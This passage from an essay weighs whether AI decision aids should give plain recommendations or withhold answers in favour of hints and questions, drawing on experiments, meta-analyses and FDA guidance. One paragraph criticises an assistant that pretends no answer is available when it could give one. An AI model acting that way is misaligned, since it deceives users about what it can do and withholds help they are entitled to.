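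The choice of questions can still steer her, though. "What would you miss about him?" calls up different memories than "What would you no longer have to put up with?" She may find this influence harder to resist than a verdict because she supplied the answers herself.

*Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes chat assistants that ask questions rather than answer them, including one for students and junior researchers choosing a research direction. That assistant draws on knowledge of the field to ask questions meant to help students work out their own interests. This approach makes most sense when the user has the missing information. A student knows things about her own interests that no model does, whereas someone asking about a medicine's side effects needs facts.

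### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

An adult who asks for an answer has usually decided she wants one. If the assistant could give it but asks her a question instead, its designers have put their view of what is good for her above her own. She may have already spent weeks on the decision and want an outside opinion, in which case more questions only repeat work she has done. The assistant's view is also information. A friend who knew something about a job she was considering but only asked how she felt about it would be hiding something useful.

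Withholding an answer can also be evasive. An assistant that replies as if no answer were available, when it could readily produce one, misleads the user about what it can do. It would be more honest to say that it is holding back a view and why, so that the user could ask for it or go elsewhere.

The case for giving hints instead of answers depends largely on whether the user needs the skill. MIT Media Lab asks when people can safely hand a task to AI without learning to do it, and when they must learn or keep the skill. A student takes a math course to learn to do mathematics without help, and her school has some authority to hold her to that. A shopkeeper who wants to know the sales tax on an order has no such aim. If she will always have a calculator, it matters very little that she can't work out the tax by hand. The objection to withholding answers is therefore much stronger for the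 shopkeeper than for the student, and a general-purpose assistant often can't tell which of them is asking.

Designers can let users choose whether to get answers, which respects their wishes and suits the even split among the investors. But users may not choose in the moment what helps them learn. When Liu and colleagues let people use the AI however they liked, 61% mainly asked for answers, and those people did worst when working without it. Chess students who could ask to see the best move also improved less than those who received only alerts.

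Copying was a sensible way for Liu's participants to finish, since they earned the same amount however many problems they solved, had no stated reason to learn fractions and did not know they would lose access to the AI. The results are more troubling for people who want to learn but take the answer because it is one click away.

Such a person could choose in advance. A student might tell the assistant on Monday to give her only hints until Friday's exam, and to make her wait a minute before she can change that setting. Because she set the rule herself, it would be hard to call it paternalistic, and it would apply when she is most tempted to copy. None of the experiments above compared choosing in advance with choosing problem by problem, so it is unknown how many people would set such a rule or keep to it.

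An assistant can also answer a question while challenging how it is framed. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* imagines people asking AI for advice in high-stakes situations, and compares the replies its author hoped for with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One of its main conclusions is that the AI should often challenge how the person has framed the decision. If someone asks which of two jobs to take, for example, the assistant could recommend one and also point out that she has not considered staying where she is, which gives her a reason to think again before acting.

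## When is a plain recommendation the better choice?

Whether an assistant should recommend a job or withhold its conclusion depends partly on which design leads people to the right answer more often, since both the assistant and a person weighing the evidence herself will sometimes be wrong. The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues gives enough figures for a rough calculation.

### The break-even point

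When the model was right, people gave its answer 82.2% of the time with a recommendation and 75.6% of the time with hypothesis-driven support. When it was wrong, they departed from its answer 26.1% and 46.7% of the time. Let p be the share of cases the model gets right, and q the share of departures from a wrong answer that reach the correct one. Then:

Accuracy with the recommendation = 0.822p + 0.261q(1 − p)

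Accuracy with hypothesis-driven support = 0.756p + 0.467q(1 − p)

The recommendation does better when the first line is larger than the second:

0.066p > 0.206q(1 − p)

p > 0.206q ÷ (0.066 + 0.206q)

If every departure is correct (q = 1), the recommendation is the better choice once the model is right in more than about 76% of cases. If half are correct, the threshold falls to about 61%. Half would be correct if people who rejected a wrong answer guessed between the other two of the three house price bands. If Le and colleagues counted every case where the person and the model were both wrong as over-reliance, as in their formula, all the remaining departures are correct and the 76% figure applies.

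With q = 1, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Model's own accuracy | People with the recommendation | People with hypothesis-driven support |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 77% | 73% |

If a model is right 90% of the time, people would do 4 points better with its recommendation than with hypothesis-driven support, and another 13 points better if they just copied it. Hypothesis-driven support beats copying only when the model is right less than about 66% of the time.

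The 76% break-even point is a rough estimate. It depends heavily on the 6.6-point gap between the two groups when the model was right, and given the published spreads, that gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. That uncertainty alone moves the break-even point between roughly 63% and 94%. The recommendation group also saw the evidence for the model's answer, so the calculation is weak evidence about a recommendation shown alone.

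It also assumes that people would match the model's right answers and depart from its wrong ones at the same rates however accurate it was, which is probably untrue. Le's participants did not know how often the model erred, but people who worked with a better model for months would probably come to trust it more and so copy more of its answers, both right and wrong. If they matched 95% of its right answers and departed from only 10% of its wrong ones, while people with hypothesis-driven support behaved as before, the break-even point would fall from 76% to 65%. But a better model would also produce better evidence, which would help the hypothesis-driven group, and its remaining mistakes might be harder for both groups to spot.

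### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

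People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended on who was stronger:

| Better performer alone | People with AI, compared with that performer |
|---|---|
| Person | g = 0.46 |
| AI | g = −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, because their review compared different experiments and did not test the cause.

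The results were worse for tasks with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) than for creative ones such as writing (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Almost all the tools discussed so far support the first kind of task.

Most experiments in the 2024 review predate chat assistants. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers' final checks covered 30 papers at each stage.

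Better models have therefore not been enough to close the gap between AI alone and people working with AI. In medicine, that gap is sometimes small. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 90%, 5 to 8 points more than the physicians who worked with it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Neither meta-analysis compared giving a recommendation with withholding one. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The negative result therefore supports letting a stronger AI decide, or getting people to follow it more often. It is only indirect evidence against withholding recommendations, in that people are less likely to use a good answer if they never see it.

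### Why overriding a stronger model costs accuracy

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to biopsy each of 1,000 lesions. An AI tool judges 900 correctly, she would judge 750 correctly on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 300 lesions, and the tool will be right on 225 of these and the doctor on the other 75.

If she overrides the tool on half of all the disagreements, she corrects about 37 of its mistakes and introduces about 112 of her own, and the total falls from 900 correct decisions to 825. To improve on the tool, she must be more than three times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. For a yes-or-no decision with unrelated mistakes, that ratio is:

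[m ÷ (1 − m)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

Here m is the tool's accuracy and h is hers. For the hotel reviews, the ratio would be about 2.2, and participants evidently weren't that selective. If she is more accurate than the tool, the ratio drops below 1 and even careless overriding helps.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons why people override good systems. They want to contribute something, especially if they are legally responsible for the result. They also underestimate how accurate the system is, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's. A hospital could correct the underestimate by telling doctors how often the tool and the doctors themselves are right, but it would be much harder to persuade doctors that their best contribution is to agree with the tool.

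### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

A missed melanoma and an unneeded biopsy lower accuracy by the same amount. In an invented example, for every 100 lesions, doctors with a recommendation miss 3 melanomas and order 5 unneeded biopsies, while doctors with hypothesis-driven support miss 1 and order 13. Accuracy is 92% with the recommendation and 86% with hypothesis-driven support. But if a miss is 20 times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy, the total harm is 65 units with the recommendation and 33 with hypothesis-driven support. With these numbers, hypothesis-driven support is better whenever a miss is more than four times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy.

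Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can do great harm. They argue that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if she prevents such errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. But high stakes do not automatically favour withholding. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians missed more needed treatments when the tool abstained than when they had no AI. A hospital would have to count the serious errors under each design, and few of the experiments so far have been large enough to do that.

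Average accuracy can also mislead when the doctor has information the tool lacks. A patient may mention something that isn't in her record, such as that her sister had melanoma or that the lesion bled only because she scratched it. Suppose the tool is right on 90 lesions in 100, but the doctor has decisive information about 5 of them, and on those 5 the tool is right only half the time. If the doctor decides those 5 herself with 90% accuracy and follows the tool on the other 95, she will be right on 92 of the 100.

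To do that, she needs to know which facts the tool has used, so that she can tell whether hers are new. The tool can list them without hiding its recommendation. A plain answer with a short list of its inputs might help her more than a balanced display of evidence she has already seen. But almost anyone can find some detail the software lacks and treat it as decisive. If she overruled the tool on 30 lesions because of such details, and only 5 of the details mattered, she could easily introduce more errors than she corrected.

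### Time and the number of cases

A design that makes people think usually takes longer, and the time has a price:

Cost per decision = (time taken × value of time) + (chance of an error × cost of an error)

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people took 19.6 seconds longer over each decision with hypothesis-driven support than with only a recommendation. If their time is worth $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 33 cents per decision. Someone who makes 200 such decisions a day would spend another 65 minutes on them.

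Withholding the recommendation has to raise accuracy by 3.3 percentage points to pay for itself when a wrong decision costs $10, but it has to prevent only one error in about 15,000 decisions when a wrong decision costs $5,000. A shop sorting customer complaints should therefore probably just show the recommendation, while a bank deciding on large loans can justify the extra seconds. These figures are based on the extra time measured in one experiment, whereas in Le's experiment withholding the recommendation took no longer.

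When there are more cases than people have time for, slower decisions leave more cases undecided, so the wages for the extra time understate the loss. At the speeds in the word-puzzle experiment, a person makes about 125 decisions an hour with a recommendation and 74 without one. To make as many correct decisions per hour, people without a recommendation would have to be about 1.7 times as accurate, which is impossible once accuracy with one passes 60%. AI help can be worthwhile for speed alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, in much less time.

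Time pressure also changes how people use advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. Under time pressure, people were quicker when the recommendation and explanation came first than in the other conditions, but they over-relied on the AI more. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without time pressure.

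In an earlier experiment with 159 people, participants who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after the timer was removed, though this was within a single session. If the same happens at work, a doctor who learns to copy the tool during busy shifts may keep copying it during quiet ones.

Urgency strengthens the case for a plain recommendation only if the tool is accurate on urgent cases, which may differ from the cases its developers tested it on.

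### Where regulators draw the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made the difference between a single answer and a list of options part of its test for regulating medical software. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
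2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets her review the basis for them independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA counts lists of options as "recommendations" here. In its September 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), the agency said that software giving one specific diagnosis or treatment fails the third criterion, but that software giving a list of options could pass, even if the list is in order of priority. The FDA reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. It also excluded software for urgent decisions, since a hurried user has too little time to consider other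 information.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a single answer still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This applies, for example, to software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and to software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

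The revision also removed urgency from the third criterion. Urgency still counts under the fourth, according to the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can therefore benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot.

The FDA has thus become somewhat more willing to accept plain answers. Its exception makes sense where the answer is clear, but someone has to decide that the alternatives are improbable, and a model that confidently misdiagnoses a melanoma will make the correct diagnosis look improbable. The FDA is also lenient in accepting ranked lists, because a doctor can treat the first item as the recommendation.

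If a product fails the test, the FDA can oversee it as a device, but the product is not banned. Withholding the answer does not always avoid that oversight. A tool that analyses photographs of skin fails the first criterion whether or not it names a diagnosis, and software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device either way.

As In-Mind notes, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI (Article 14). A person could oversee either a tool that recommends or one that withholds its conclusions, and the meta-analyses suggest that her presence alone will not make the result better than the AI's.

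### Which conditions favour which design?

The reasons to give a plain recommendation often conflict with the reasons to withhold it. A junior doctor on a night shift needs a fast, accurate answer for the patient in front of her, but she also needs practice for the patients she will see without the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not cover learning or skill retention. A hospital might give her plain answers on the ward and hints in training sessions, though no experiment described here has tested this.

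| Condition | Design it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about half the time | Hypothesis-driven support | Experiment, on house prices |
| The model is right well over three-quarters of the time | Recommendation | Calculation from the same experiment, assuming fixed rates |
| The model is clearly more accurate than the user | Recommendation, or letting the model decide | Meta-analyses for the cost of the user's final say; reasoning for the choice of design |
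| The user is more accurate than the model | Recommendation she is free to reject | Meta-analysis, which did not test withholding |
| The user knows relevant facts the model lacks | Recommendation with a list of the facts it used | Reasoning |
| The decision is urgent | Recommendation, if the tool is accurate on urgent cases | Experiment for the gain in speed and the extra over-reliance; reasoning for the choice |
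| There are many cases and each error is cheap | Recommendation | Reasoning, using times from an experiment |
| One kind of error is far worse than the others | Whichever design produces fewest of those errors | Reasoning |
| The user must learn or keep the skill | Hints or explanations without the answer | Experiments on nutrition and school mathematics |
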